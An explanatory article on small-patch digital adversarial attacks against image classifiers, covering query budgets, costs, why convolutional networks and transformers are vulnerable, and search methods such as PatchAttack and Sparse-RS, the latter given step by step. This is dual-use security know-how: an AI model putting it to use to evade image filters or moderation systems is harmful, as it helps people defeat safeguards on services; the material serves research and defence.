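# Small-patch digital attacks on image classifiers and the number of queries they need

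## What is a digital patch attack, and what counts as a query?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "banana". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of labelled images. In 2013 two research groups independently found a way to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier answer wrongly, according to a taxonomy of machine learning attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025). Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

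A patch attack completely overwrites one small area of an image and leaves the rest alone, whereas the most familiar adversarial examples change every pixel by an amount too faint to notice. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a perceptible but localised change. In a digital patch attack, the attacker edits the image file directly and submits it to the classifier, so there is no need to print or photograph the patch.

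### What the classifier returns

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the software rescales them to the range 0 to 1 before the network processes them. The network then computes one score for each class, so a network that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign produces 43 scores. The scores are normally scaled to add up to 1, and people read them as degrees of confidence. The class with the highest score is the top label.

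An attacker can learn much more from a classifier's scores than from its top label alone. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a stop sign a score of 0.93 for "stop", and an edit to the photograph lowers that score to 0.80. An attacker who can read the scores learns that the edit helped, but one who can read only the label learns almost nothing, because the top label is still "stop".

Commercial services have varied in how much they reveal. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) gave three examples in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Clarifai's detector of unsafe images returned a probability for any image. Google Cloud Vision returned scores only for some of the highest-ranked classes, and these did not add up to 1. Google Photos labeled pictures but gave no scores.

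### The patch formula

Call the original image x, the altered image x', the mask M and the patch content d. Then

`x' = (1 - M) * x + M * d`

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The mask is a grid of the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel that the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else. Where M is 0, the second term vanishes and the original pixel stays. Where M is 1, the first term vanishes and the pixel takes its value from d.

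If a pixel has a red value of 0.8 and the patch has a red value of 0.1 at that spot, the new value inside the mask is (1 - 1) * 0.8 + 1 * 0.1 = 0.1, so the old value has no effect. A faint whole-image attack instead adds a small change to the old value. If the attacker may change each number by at most 0.05, the same pixel can only end up between 0.75 and 0.85. The patch replacement formula also appears in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on a defence against patches. Some papers, such as *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), put the 0s inside the patch and the 1s outside, which changes only the notation.

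A patch is a localised change that replaces the pixels in its mask with any values an image file can hold. The mask is often a square, but the formula also works for an irregular shape or several separate pieces.

The image under attack is the victim image, and its correct class is the victim class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class in advance, the target class, and succeeds only if the top label of x' is that class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the top label is any wrong class. With 43 classes, an untargeted attacker has 42 acceptable labels and a targeted attacker has one, so targeted attacks are harder and succeed less often. A victim-target pair is a victim class and a different target class, so 43 classes give 43 x 42 = 1,806 pairs. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images, or of pairs, on which the attack succeeds.

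A patch attack is only interesting if the patch's size is limited. With an unlimited mask, an attacker could replace the whole stop sign with a photograph of a banana, and "banana" would then be the correct answer.

### How large is one per cent?

Researchers report patch size either in pixels or as a share of the image, which can give very different impressions of the same patch. A common input size for classifiers is 224 x 224, or 50,176 pixels. One per cent of that is about 502 pixels, roughly a 22 x 22 square. A 20 x 20 patch has 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image. With three colour values per pixel, the attacker still has 1,200 numbers to choose.

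| Image size | Total pixels | 1% of the area | One pixel | A 20 x 20 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 x 32 | 1,024 | about 10 pixels | 0.098% | 39% |
| 224 x 224 | 50,176 | about 502 pixels | 0.002% | 0.8% |
| 299 x 299 | 89,401 | about 894 pixels | 0.001% | 0.4% |

A single pixel covers the same share of a 32 x 32 image as a 7 x 7 square does of a 224 x 224 image. A one-pixel attack on such small images is therefore less extreme than it sounds.

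### Files and stickers

Anyone who can submit a file directly to a model can mount a digital attack, including a customer of a paid image-labelling service or a user who uploads a picture to a site with an automatic filter. Someone standing in front of a camera normally cannot, because they can change the scene but cannot directly set the pixel values the camera records.

The person in front of the camera has the harder job. A sticker on a traffic sign has to work from several distances and angles, in changing light and through some blur, and a patch that meets such a demand for transform-robustness costs more to find. A digital patch has to work once, on one image, in one position. It can be extremely fragile and still succeed. When Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, moved one of their single-image patches sideways by a single pixel, the classifier went back to the original class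 with high confidence. The digital attacker can live with that, since the file arrives as sent. (A service that rescales or recompresses its uploads brings some of the distortion back.)

### Three levels of access

Attackers also differ in what they can learn about the model. A white-box attacker has access to its weights and gradients. A gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower a given score, so the attacker can improve the whole patch in one step. NIST defines "white-box" more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst possible adversary.

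A score-based attacker cannot see the model's internals and works from its confidence scores. A hard-label attacker sees only the top label, and much of the literature calls this kind of attack decision-based. Both are black-box attacks. Either attacker may also have a substitute model, prepare a patch on it with full white-box access, and then try the patch on the real target.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how an attacker's level of access affects the number of queries needed, using targeted attacks that add faint noise to the whole image, on one classifier. With access to all the scores, their method needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, the median was 49,624, and with the label alone it was 2.7 million. Later methods need far fewer queries, and patches behave differently from faint noise, so for patch attacks these figures show only that less access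 means more queries.

### Three early attacks

The patch that made the idea widely known was physical. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a colourful round sticker and placed it on a table beside a banana. Adding the sticker changed the classifier's label for the photograph from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues made the patch using white-box access and gradient-based training. At each step they pasted the current patch onto a random image at a random position, scale and rotation, then adjusted its content to raise the average log-probability of "toaster" across these cases. The finished patch was universal, meaning that it worked on scenes not used to train it. Their explanation was that a classifier trained to give one label per picture learns to detect the most salient item, and that the patch is more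 salient than any real object. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster at the same size, and it was much less effective.

A universal patch has to be relatively large. Karmon and colleagues read Brown and colleagues' results as showing that the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, and that a version disguised as an ordinary design needed about 35%. Brown and colleagues noted that fooling a classifier on one known image at one known position takes a much smaller change.

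Karmon and colleagues took up that easier problem with a purely digital patch, LaVAN (for "localized and visible adversarial noise"). It measured 42 x 42 pixels in a 299 x 299 image, about 2% of the area, and they placed it near a corner to avoid covering the main object. They too had white-box access. For each combination of image, target class and location, they followed the gradients for up to 10,000 steps to raise the target class's score and lower the currently highest score. Over roughly a hundred random combinations, the target class became the top label in 91% of cases and reached at least 90% confidence in 79%. In 98% of cases, the original class was no longer the top label.

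The patch behind those figures could take any numerical value, including values far outside the 0-to-1 range of a real image. Karmon and colleagues compare this to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. An ordinary image file can't store such a patch, so the 91% applies to an attack on the network's numerical input, which an outsider submitting files doesn't control.

They also tested patches restricted to valid pixel values, in a harder setting where each patch had to work on images it was not trained on. They made patches for 14 target classes and placed each on 100 test images. The target class became the top label in 74.1% of attempts, compared with 89% for unrestricted patches in the same test. The 74.1% figure is more informative for attacks on real files, and it is still high for a patch that covers 2% of the picture and none of the main object.

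*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) presents an attack that changes only one pixel, the smallest possible mask, and needs the classifier's confidence scores but not white-box access. It searches for the pixel using a method called differential evolution. Each candidate is described by five numbers (the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values), and the search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round, the attack makes 400 new candidates by combining the numbers of existing ones, tests each on the classifier, and keeps a new one only if it scores better than the candidate it would replace. The search runs for up to 100 rounds.

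In the best-known result, Su and colleagues changed a network's answer on 63.5% to 72.9% of images by altering one pixel, depending on which of three networks they attacked. The images were 32 x 32 pixels and came from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged copies. The attack counted as successful on an image if any of nine separate targeted searches succeeded. Searches for a single chosen target class succeeded on between 17% and 23% of images.

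On the original, cleaner CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly, the success rate of one-pixel attacks fell to between 22.6% and 35.2% for untargeted attacks and between 3.6% and 6% for targeted ones. On 150 larger images of 227 x 227 pixels, an untargeted one-pixel attack on the older network AlexNet succeeded 16% of the time.

The search also took many evaluations, averaging between 12,400 and 25,600 depending on the network. Each evaluation means submitting one altered image and reading the scores.

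### What a query is, and why it costs something

A query is one image submitted to the model and one answer received. Every submission counts, including the many that do not improve the attack, so a single round of the one-pixel search uses 400 queries. Gradient steps on the attacker's own copy of a model, such as the 10,000 steps of a LaVAN search, do not count because they send nothing to anyone else's system.

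Experimenters usually set a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image before the attack counts as failed. A success rate means little without the budget, since a larger one gives the same method more chances. Some published average query counts include failed attacks and others don't. NIST says the number of queries is the main challenge for black-box attacks in general, and reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

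Some commercial classifiers charge for queries. Ilyas and colleagues reported that in 2018 Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, as of September 2025, lists the first 1,000 label requests each month as free and the rest, up to five million, at $1.50 per 1,000. At that rate, a search of 16,000 queries costs $22.50, and one of 500 queries is free. Attacking one image for each of 1,806 victim-target pairs, at 500 queries per image, would take 903,000 queries and cost about $1,350 if done in one month. For a single image, price is a serious obstacle only for the methods that use the most queries.

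Queries also take time. If a service takes a tenth of a second to answer and the attacker waits for each reply before sending the next query, 500 queries take less than a minute and a million take about 28 hours. Sending many queries at once is faster, but in some searches the attacker needs the last answer to choose the next image, and many services limit how fast one customer can send queries.

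The risk of detection is harder to measure. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) already treated each query as carrying some cost or some risk of detection. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that some queries are much riskier than others. On a site that filters uploads, submitting an ordinary picture has almost no consequences for the user, but a picture that the filter flags as forbidden can lead to throttling, suspension or a ban. They therefore score an attack by adding a small penalty for every query and a further, much larger penalty for every query that the system flags.

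By that accounting, two attacks with the same number of queries can differ widely in how practical they are, and a few hundred queries may already be too many for one account if a large share of them set off the filter. On a paid labelling service that treats no label as forbidden, every query costs the same, so the total number of queries is a fair measure.

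## Why can a small patch and a few hundred queries be enough?

A patch that covers 1% of an image can change a classifier's label, and an attacker can often find such a patch in a few hundred queries. These two facts have different causes. A classifier could be vulnerable to small patches but still be hard to attack if working patches were too rare to find using only the classifier's scores.

### Why a small area can decide the label

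A convolutional neural network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. Later layers apply more filters to the output of earlier ones. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, reduces a 224 x 224 image to a 7 x 7 grid of feature cells, each of which describes one part of the picture. It averages the 49 cells and computes a raw score for each class from the average. Raw scores can be any number; the network converts them to confidences between 0 and 1 at the end. Because each raw score is a weighted sum, scoring every cell separately and then averaging the scores would give the same result.

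Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 2 points in every cell, and a patch controls 4 of the 49 cells. The other 45 cells give the correct class a lead of 45 × 2 = 90 points. To reverse the result, the target class must lead by more than 90 points in total across the 4 patched cells, or more than 22.5 points per cell on average.

If each cell had one vote, 4 cells could never beat 45. In an average, though, a single cell can contribute any amount, and nothing in an ordinary network rules out a value of -22.5. (Some defences work by capping what each cell can contribute.)

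The patch can produce such extreme values because its pixels can take any value an image file can hold. A filter's output can change by at most the largest change to any pixel, multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. A faint attack that changes each value by at most 0.05 is therefore up to 20 times weaker at each filter position than a patch that can change a value by 1. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested this with white-box attacks on a single 16 x 16 square, 0.5% of the image. With no limit on how much each pixel could change, the attack changed the label of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 39.4% of images. When they limited the change to about 3% of the full range, so that people could not see it, the figure fell to 2.9%.

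The content of the patch matters much more than the area it covers. Gu and colleagues compared optimised squares with squares of the same size damaged by ordinary noise, blur and similar corruptions at the highest severity. Corrupting 32 squares, about 16% of the image, changed ResNet-50's label in 3.7% of cases, while optimising a single square changed it in 30.6%.

A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In deep networks these fields are large and overlap, so a patch usually reaches more than the 4 cells in the toy case. If it reached 16, the remaining 33 would contribute 66 points, and the 16 would only have to average below about -4.1.

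Overlapping receptive fields also make a patch's position important. On ResNet-18, Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre of the image succeeded more often than patches near the edge. The main object in a photograph is usually in the middle, so they repeated the test on images with the object in a corner, and central patches still succeeded more often. They suggest that this is because central pixels affect more of the network's units.

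### How attention changes the arithmetic

A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, typically 196 tiles of 16 x 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects the information for the final label. In each layer, the new value of token i is a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights

`a_ij = exp(Z_ij) / (exp(Z_i0) + exp(Z_i1) + ... + exp(Z_iN))`

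where Z_ij measures how well token j matches token i. This weighting is called attention.

In the convolutional toy case, 4 cells out of 49 always have 8% of the weight, but in attention a token's weight depends on the match scores. With 197 tokens and equal match scores, each token gets a weight of 0.5%. If one token's match score rises by 10, its exponential grows by a factor of about 22,000 and its weight rises to 99%. A patch that covers one tile can then replace almost everything the layer would have gathered from the rest of the image.

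To do this, the patch must match nearly every other token at once. The match score multiplies two vectors, one computed from the token that receives information and one from the token that supplies it. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that the receiving vectors tend to lie close together, far from the supplying ones. Moving the patch's supplying vector towards that cluster makes the patch the best match for most tokens. Training makes this easier because the trained weights greatly amplify some directions. In the first layer of the transformer ViT-B, the largest amplification was about 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

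Gu and colleagues found transformers less robust to small patches than convolutional networks. Earlier studies had often found transformers more robust, but mostly against changes spread over the whole image. The team trained ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, DeiT-small, in the same way, and attacked both with white-box access. One patch aligned with a single tile changed DeiT-small's label on 61.5% of images, about twice the rate for ResNet-50. Two such patches changed the label on 95.4% of images for DeiT-small and 59.3% for ResNet-50. Targeted attacks with one patch succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50.

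Several of their further tests suggest that attention is the cause. MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts the image into tiles but has no attention, was about as robust as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. The attack's success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9% when the patch no longer lined up with one tile.

Lovisotto and colleagues optimised the patch to attract attention directly. They placed a 16 x 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 0.1%, and ResNet-50's from 80.6% to 49.0%. The corner placement favours ResNet-50, which is most vulnerable to patches in the centre.

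These are white-box results, so they show that tiny working patches exist, but not that an attacker without access to the model's internals can find them. Lovisotto and colleagues also ran an attack that uses only the model's output scores, on the same models and with the same patch size. It left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 70.8%. Attention still made the transformer easier to attack, but without gradients the attacker failed to exploit most of this weakness.

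It is also less clear how much position matters for transformers than for convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues found that optimised patches worked about equally well anywhere on a small DeiT model. But Shi, Han and colleagues (*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, 2021) started from random noise over the whole image and found that they could remove the noise completely from some regions, while in others it was essential to the wrong label. This is probably because a fully optimised patch can attract attention from any tile, whereas the effect of unoptimised content depends more on what it covers. With few queries, an attacker's patch is closer to unoptimised, so the attacker still has to search for a good position.

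More recent work makes it hard to rank the two types of network. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted four transformers to detect people, then attacked them with realistic patches made using techniques developed for convolutional networks. Success rates ranged from 40% to 99.97%. Two versions of the same Google model, which differed in pre-training, had rates of 40% and 66%, so training can matter as much as design.

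In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) compared seven networks using only queries. Their score-based attack paints short coloured bars on the image, so its mask is in several pieces. The table gives their untargeted results on 500 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries per image and a nominal 2% of the area. The 2% applies to the average across images, so a single image can exceed it. Failed attacks count as 10,000 queries in the averages.

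| Network | Type | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 100% | 176 |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 100% | 180 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 99.8% | 592 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 99.6% | 653 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 98.4% | 780 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 98.4% | 796 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 95.2% | 1,131 |

The transformers were not easier to attack here, and ViT-B/16 was the hardest model of all. However, targeted attacks with the same limits succeeded on 70.8% of images against ViT-B/16 and only 43.0% against ResNet-50. Thin bars scattered over many tiles may not exploit attention the way a single aligned square does, but Gupta and colleagues did not test that explanation.

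### Why searching is cheaper than measuring a gradient

A score-based attacker could try to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker can compute directly. The direct way is to raise one pixel value slightly, submit the image, record how the score changes, and repeat this for each of the remaining values. A 224 x 224 colour image has 224 x 224 x 3 = 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged image. The attacker would then use the gradient to change the image slightly, and would need a new gradient for the next change.

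Only 1,200 values can change in a 20 x 20 patch, so estimating the gradient one value at a time takes 1,201 queries. That is far fewer than for the whole image, but still more than a few hundred, and it covers only one step at one patch position. Methods that estimate the gradient from random changes to many pixels at once need fewer queries but are less exact. Testing pixels individually takes many queries even without gradients. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) note in *Sparse-RS* that one earlier method needs eight queries per pixel, about 400,000 in all, just for its opening phase.

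The attacker needs only one image that the classifier mislabels, not the gradient. Searching a family of patches that a few numbers can describe is often enough to find one. Each of Gupta and colleagues' bars has a fixed length and width, so six numbers define it: two for position, one for angle and three for colour.

Suppose a share p of the candidates in such a family fool the model on a given image. An attacker who tries candidates at random succeeds on each query with probability p. The first success comes on query k with probability (1 - p)^(k-1) x p, and the average number of queries needed is 1/p. If p is 0.5%, the average is 200. The median is ln 2 / -ln(1 - p), or about 138, which is lower because a few very long searches raise the average.

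| Share of candidates that work | Average queries | Median queries | Chance of failing within 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 14 | almost 0 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 138 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 1,386 | 78% |
| 0.005% | 20,000 | 13,863 | 98% |

This formula does not depend on the size of the family. A 20 x 20 patch fits into a 224 x 224 image in 205 x 205 = 42,025 positions. If a patch with fixed content worked in 210 of them, random trials would take about 200 queries on average, and they would take just as many in a family a thousand times larger with the same share of successes. A small family limits the number of queries, since the attacker can eventually try everything, but the search is fast only if a large enough share of the patches work.

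In this model, difficult images can also dominate the average number of queries. If p is 5% on half the images and 0.05% on the other half, the average is (20 + 2,000) / 2 = 1,010 queries, even though half the images need only about 20.

Random trials use only the final success or failure. With scores, the attacker can keep partial progress and so needs fewer queries. Suppose a patch works only if its position is among the best 5% and its colour is among the best 5%. A random trial gets both right 0.25% of the time, so the attacker needs 400 queries on average. If the scores show when the position is right, the attacker can fix it and then search for the colour, which takes 20 + 20 = 40 queries on average. Real scores are rarely so clear, but in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, a guided search needed about a tenth as many queries as a random strategy when the attacker could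 make only small changes.

### Square Attack

In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) made the case for simple search with well-chosen shapes. Their score-based attack covers the whole image rather than a patch. It may change every pixel value, but by no more than 0.05 in the main experiments.

The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in random colours within that limit. At each step it picks a square at random and gives it a new random colour shift. It keeps the change only if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. The squares begin at 5% of the image area and shrink on a fixed schedule, so early steps make large changes and later steps refine them.

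To see which choices mattered, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran several versions of the attack against ResNet-50 on 1,000 images. Every version eventually succeeded on every image, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Shape of each change | Direction of the change | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | random for every pixel | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | same for all pixels, per colour | 339 | 53 |
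| square | random for every pixel | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | same for all pixels, per colour | 93 | 16 |
| square | same for all pixels, per colour | 73 | 11 |

With the same search rule throughout, better shapes cut the average number of queries by a factor of more than five. Bandits, a rival attack that estimates gradients, averaged 727 queries on the same network and failed on 1.4% of images. On a different network, a version of VGG-16, Square Attack's median was one query, so the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

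The gap between the mean of 73 and the median of 11 also fits the point about difficult images. If every image had the same p, the median would be about 50.

Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that squares work well because the network's filters are square. A filter responds most when the changed pixels fill its whole window, and for a given number of pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. A 20 x 20 square contains 18 x 18 = 324 complete 3 x 3 windows. A 4 x 100 rectangle has the same area but contains only 196, and 400 isolated pixels contain none. This reasoning covers only the first layer of a convolutional network, and it is not a general rule for patches. Gupta and colleagues' bars work very well even though they are at most two pixels wide, so a single bar contains no complete 3 x 3 window.

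Square Attack can change the whole image, so its query counts do not apply to patch attacks, but Croce and colleagues adapted its search rule to patches and other small masks. The rule remains common in query attacks, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

### Is there a theoretical minimum?

An attack that succeeds in 500 queries shows that 500 can be enough, but another attack might need only 50. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no attack can succeed with fewer than a given number of queries.

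*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves bounds of this kind for two-class tasks where each query returns only a label. It assumes that the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for changing every possible input, with a limit on the total size of each change. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could.

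Their main theorem rests on counting. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can tell apart at most 2^q situations, and so can choose among at most 2^q rules. Let s be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers that any single rule would defeat, and k the chance of failure that the attacker accepts. Then

`q >= log2((1 - k) / s)`

If no rule defeats more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure needs at least 20 queries. This minimum is high when training could have produced many very different decision boundaries.

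A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke constructed a simple task on which the minimum number of queries needed to attack such a classifier grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Every stretch of the boundary depends on different examples, so an attacker who learns about one part learns little about the rest. Attacking a straight-line classifier on the same task should take only a constant number of queries, because two points determine the line. Głuch and Urbanke also argue that the minimum for a small type of neural network that separates two spheres grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, although part of the argument rests on a conjecture.

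Bounds proportional to 150,528 dimensions do not apply to patch attacks, so they do not rule out attacks with a few hundred queries. The bounds concern learning a rule for all images, while a patch attacker wants to change one particular image, which Głuch and Urbanke treat as a different question. A patch is also limited in area rather than in the total size of the change, and a score-based attacker gets much more information from each query than a yes or no.

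Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, come closer by studying how many label queries it takes to be certain whether any allowed change to a single input would alter its label. The number depends heavily on what one already knows about the classifier. If its boundary is a straight line in the plane and the allowed changes form a diamond around the input, querying the four corners is enough. If the changes form a disc, no finite number of queries gives certainty, but a finite number is enough with a small tolerance at the edge. If the classifier gives a different label at just one unknown point, no finite number is enough even with that tolerance.

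That last example is also the worst case for a patch search. A 20 x 20 patch has 1,200 values with 256 levels each, so it has about 10^2890 possible contents at one position. An attacker could not find the right one by trial if only one of them fooled the model, but would need about 200 tries if one in 200 did. Both cases are consistent with the theory, and only experiments can show which is closer to a real network. No known theorem sets a minimum of hundreds of queries for a patch on a single image, and in principle the first attempt can succeed.

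*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a study of language models, proves that the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the amount of information each answer reveals. Suppose only one of the 42,025 positions works. If each answer could rule out half of the remaining positions, 16 queries would be enough to find it. If each answer only reveals whether the position just tried works, the search takes about 21,000 queries on average.

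## How does random search find a patch from confidence scores?

A score-based attacker has to find both a position and content for a patch. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) identifies gradient estimation and random search as the two common approaches. Random search, which Square Attack uses, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It works well when the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels.

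### Plain rectangles

An early version of this search came from research on ordinary distortions rather than attacks. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) studied which everyday changes make a classifier fail, including objects that partly cover a face. They placed three rectangles of zero-valued pixels on photographs of faces. The coordinates of two opposite corners define a rectangle, so 12 numbers describe all three.

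They searched with the Metropolis algorithm, a standard sampling method. At each of 1,000 steps, it shifts the rectangles' corners slightly at random and rates the new arrangement. The rating is the classifier's probability of naming the wrong person, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the rectangles cover more pixels. If the rating rises, the search accepts the change. If it falls, the search accepts the change with a probability equal to the new rating divided by the old one. Accepting some lower ratings helps the search leave arrangements that no small shift would improve.

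Relatively small rectangles could change the predicted name, and in many cases a box over the nose was enough. Fawzi and Frossard showed examples but gave no success rate. Yang and colleagues later measured one by running the same kind of search, with grey rectangles, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 classified only 0.4% of them correctly, but the rectangles covered 18% of the image on average. The search used all 10,000 allowed queries every time because it picks the best of 10,000 samples instead of stopping at the first success. A grey box hides evidence for the correct class but adds none for the target class, and in targeted attacks the search reached the target class in only 23% of cases while covering 72% of the image.

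### Ready-made textures

Yang and colleagues' own attack, PatchAttack, replaces sampling with reinforcement learning. A small neural network, the agent, assigns a probability to each possible choice of position and size. It samples an arrangement, the attacker submits the image, and the scores determine a reward. For untargeted attacks the reward is

`ln(1 - confidence in the correct class) - (covered area) / σ²`

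where σ sets how heavily area counts. Training then makes choices with high rewards more likely. Every arrangement that the agent samples costs a query, so the agent's training uses up the budget.

The simpler version, MPA, places rectangles of a single colour. The stronger version, TPA, fills square patches with textures from a dictionary, and needs no area penalty because the patch size is fixed. To build the dictionary, Yang and colleagues ran ImageNet training photographs through the network VGG-19 and recorded which visual features tend to occur together in each class. They grouped these records into 30 clusters per class and generated one texture image for each cluster, 30,000 in all. The agent chooses five numbers per patch: one for the texture, two for where to crop it and two for where to place the crop in the victim image. If one patch is not enough, a new agent adds another, so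 the mask is often in several pieces.

These are the results against ResNet-50, including the rerun of the sampled rectangles:

| Attack | Goal | Result | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sampled grey rectangles | untargeted | 0.4% still correct | 18.1% | 10,000 |
| MPA, coloured rectangles | untargeted | 0% still correct | 5.4% | 9,681 |
| TPA, up to 8 patches of 2% | untargeted | 0.3% still correct | 3.1% | 983 |
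| sampled grey rectangles | targeted | 23.2% reach target | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| MPA, coloured rectangles | targeted | 25.9% reach target | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| TPA, up to 10 patches of 2% | targeted | 97.6% reach target | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| TPA, up to 10 patches of 4% | targeted | 99.7% reach target | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| TPA, up to 10 patches of 10% | targeted | 100% reach target | 15.4% | 3,747 |

In the last three rows, larger patches needed fewer queries. Nearly doubling the average area, from 7.8% to 15.4%, cut the average number of queries by three quarters.

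Most of the improvement in success came from the textures rather than the learning. When Yang and colleagues gave the Metropolis sampler the same dictionary, with ten patches of 4%, it reached the target class in 99.8% of cases and covered 10.9% of the image. However, it needed 14,345 queries, compared with 8,643 for the agent. Building the dictionary requires no queries, but the attacker needs labelled photographs of the target class and a second network.

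### Sparse-RS, step by step

Sparse-RS, published by Croce and colleagues in 2022, needs neither a dictionary nor a second network. It is a general recipe for attacks that change only a few pixels, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a random mask of the allowed size, fill it with random colours, submit the image and record the loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal.
2. Make a random change to the mask, the colours or both.
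3. Paste the new colours into a clean copy of the original image and submit it.
4. If the loss has fallen, keep the new version. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2, with smaller and smaller changes, until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Unlike the Metropolis algorithm, this search never accepts a worse version. It always uses the full number of pixels allowed, and it picks colours at random from the eight whose three channels are each 0 or 1. These values are the extremes of the range, chosen because larger changes should fool the network sooner.

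For an untargeted attack the loss is the margin

`L = f_y - (the largest f_r among the other classes)`

where f_r is the raw score of class r and y is the correct class. The margin is positive while the correct class leads, and the attack has succeeded once it drops below zero. An attacker who sees only confidences can still work it out, because the difference between two raw scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of the confidences. If the correct class has a confidence of 0.80 and the runner-up 0.10, the margin is ln(0.80 / 0.10), or about 2.08.

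For a targeted attack with target class t and K classes, the loss is the cross-entropy

`L = -f_t + ln(exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + ... + exp(f_K))`

which equals minus the logarithm of the target class's confidence. Raising that confidence from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the loss from 4.61 to 3.00. Below ln 2, about 0.69, the target class has more than half of the total confidence and must be the top label. The logarithm is useful early on, when the target class may have almost no confidence: going from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lowers the loss by as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2. (A service that rounds its scores to two decimals would hide that early progress.)

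### Scattered pixels

The first version of Sparse-RS may change any k pixels, anywhere in the image. These pixels do not form a patch, but the results show how well the search rule works when it can choose which pixels to change. At each step, the search drops some of its current pixels and adds the same number of new ones in random colours. With k = 150, it swaps about 22 pixels at a time for the first 50 queries and 2 at a time by the end of a 10,000-query run.

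Croce and colleagues tested whether shrinking the swaps matters. Keeping them small throughout gave a high success rate but clearly raised the median number of queries, while keeping them very large throughout lowered the success rate.

The attacks used ImageNet photographs, drawn from a set of 500, that the networks had classified correctly. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries, and targeted attacks up to 100,000. VGG here is a version of VGG-16.

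| Pixels changed | Goal | Network | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | untargeted | VGG | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| 50 (0.1%) | untargeted | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| 150 (0.3%) | untargeted | VGG | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| 150 (0.3%) | untargeted | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| 150 (0.3%) | targeted | VGG | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| 150 (0.3%) | targeted | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

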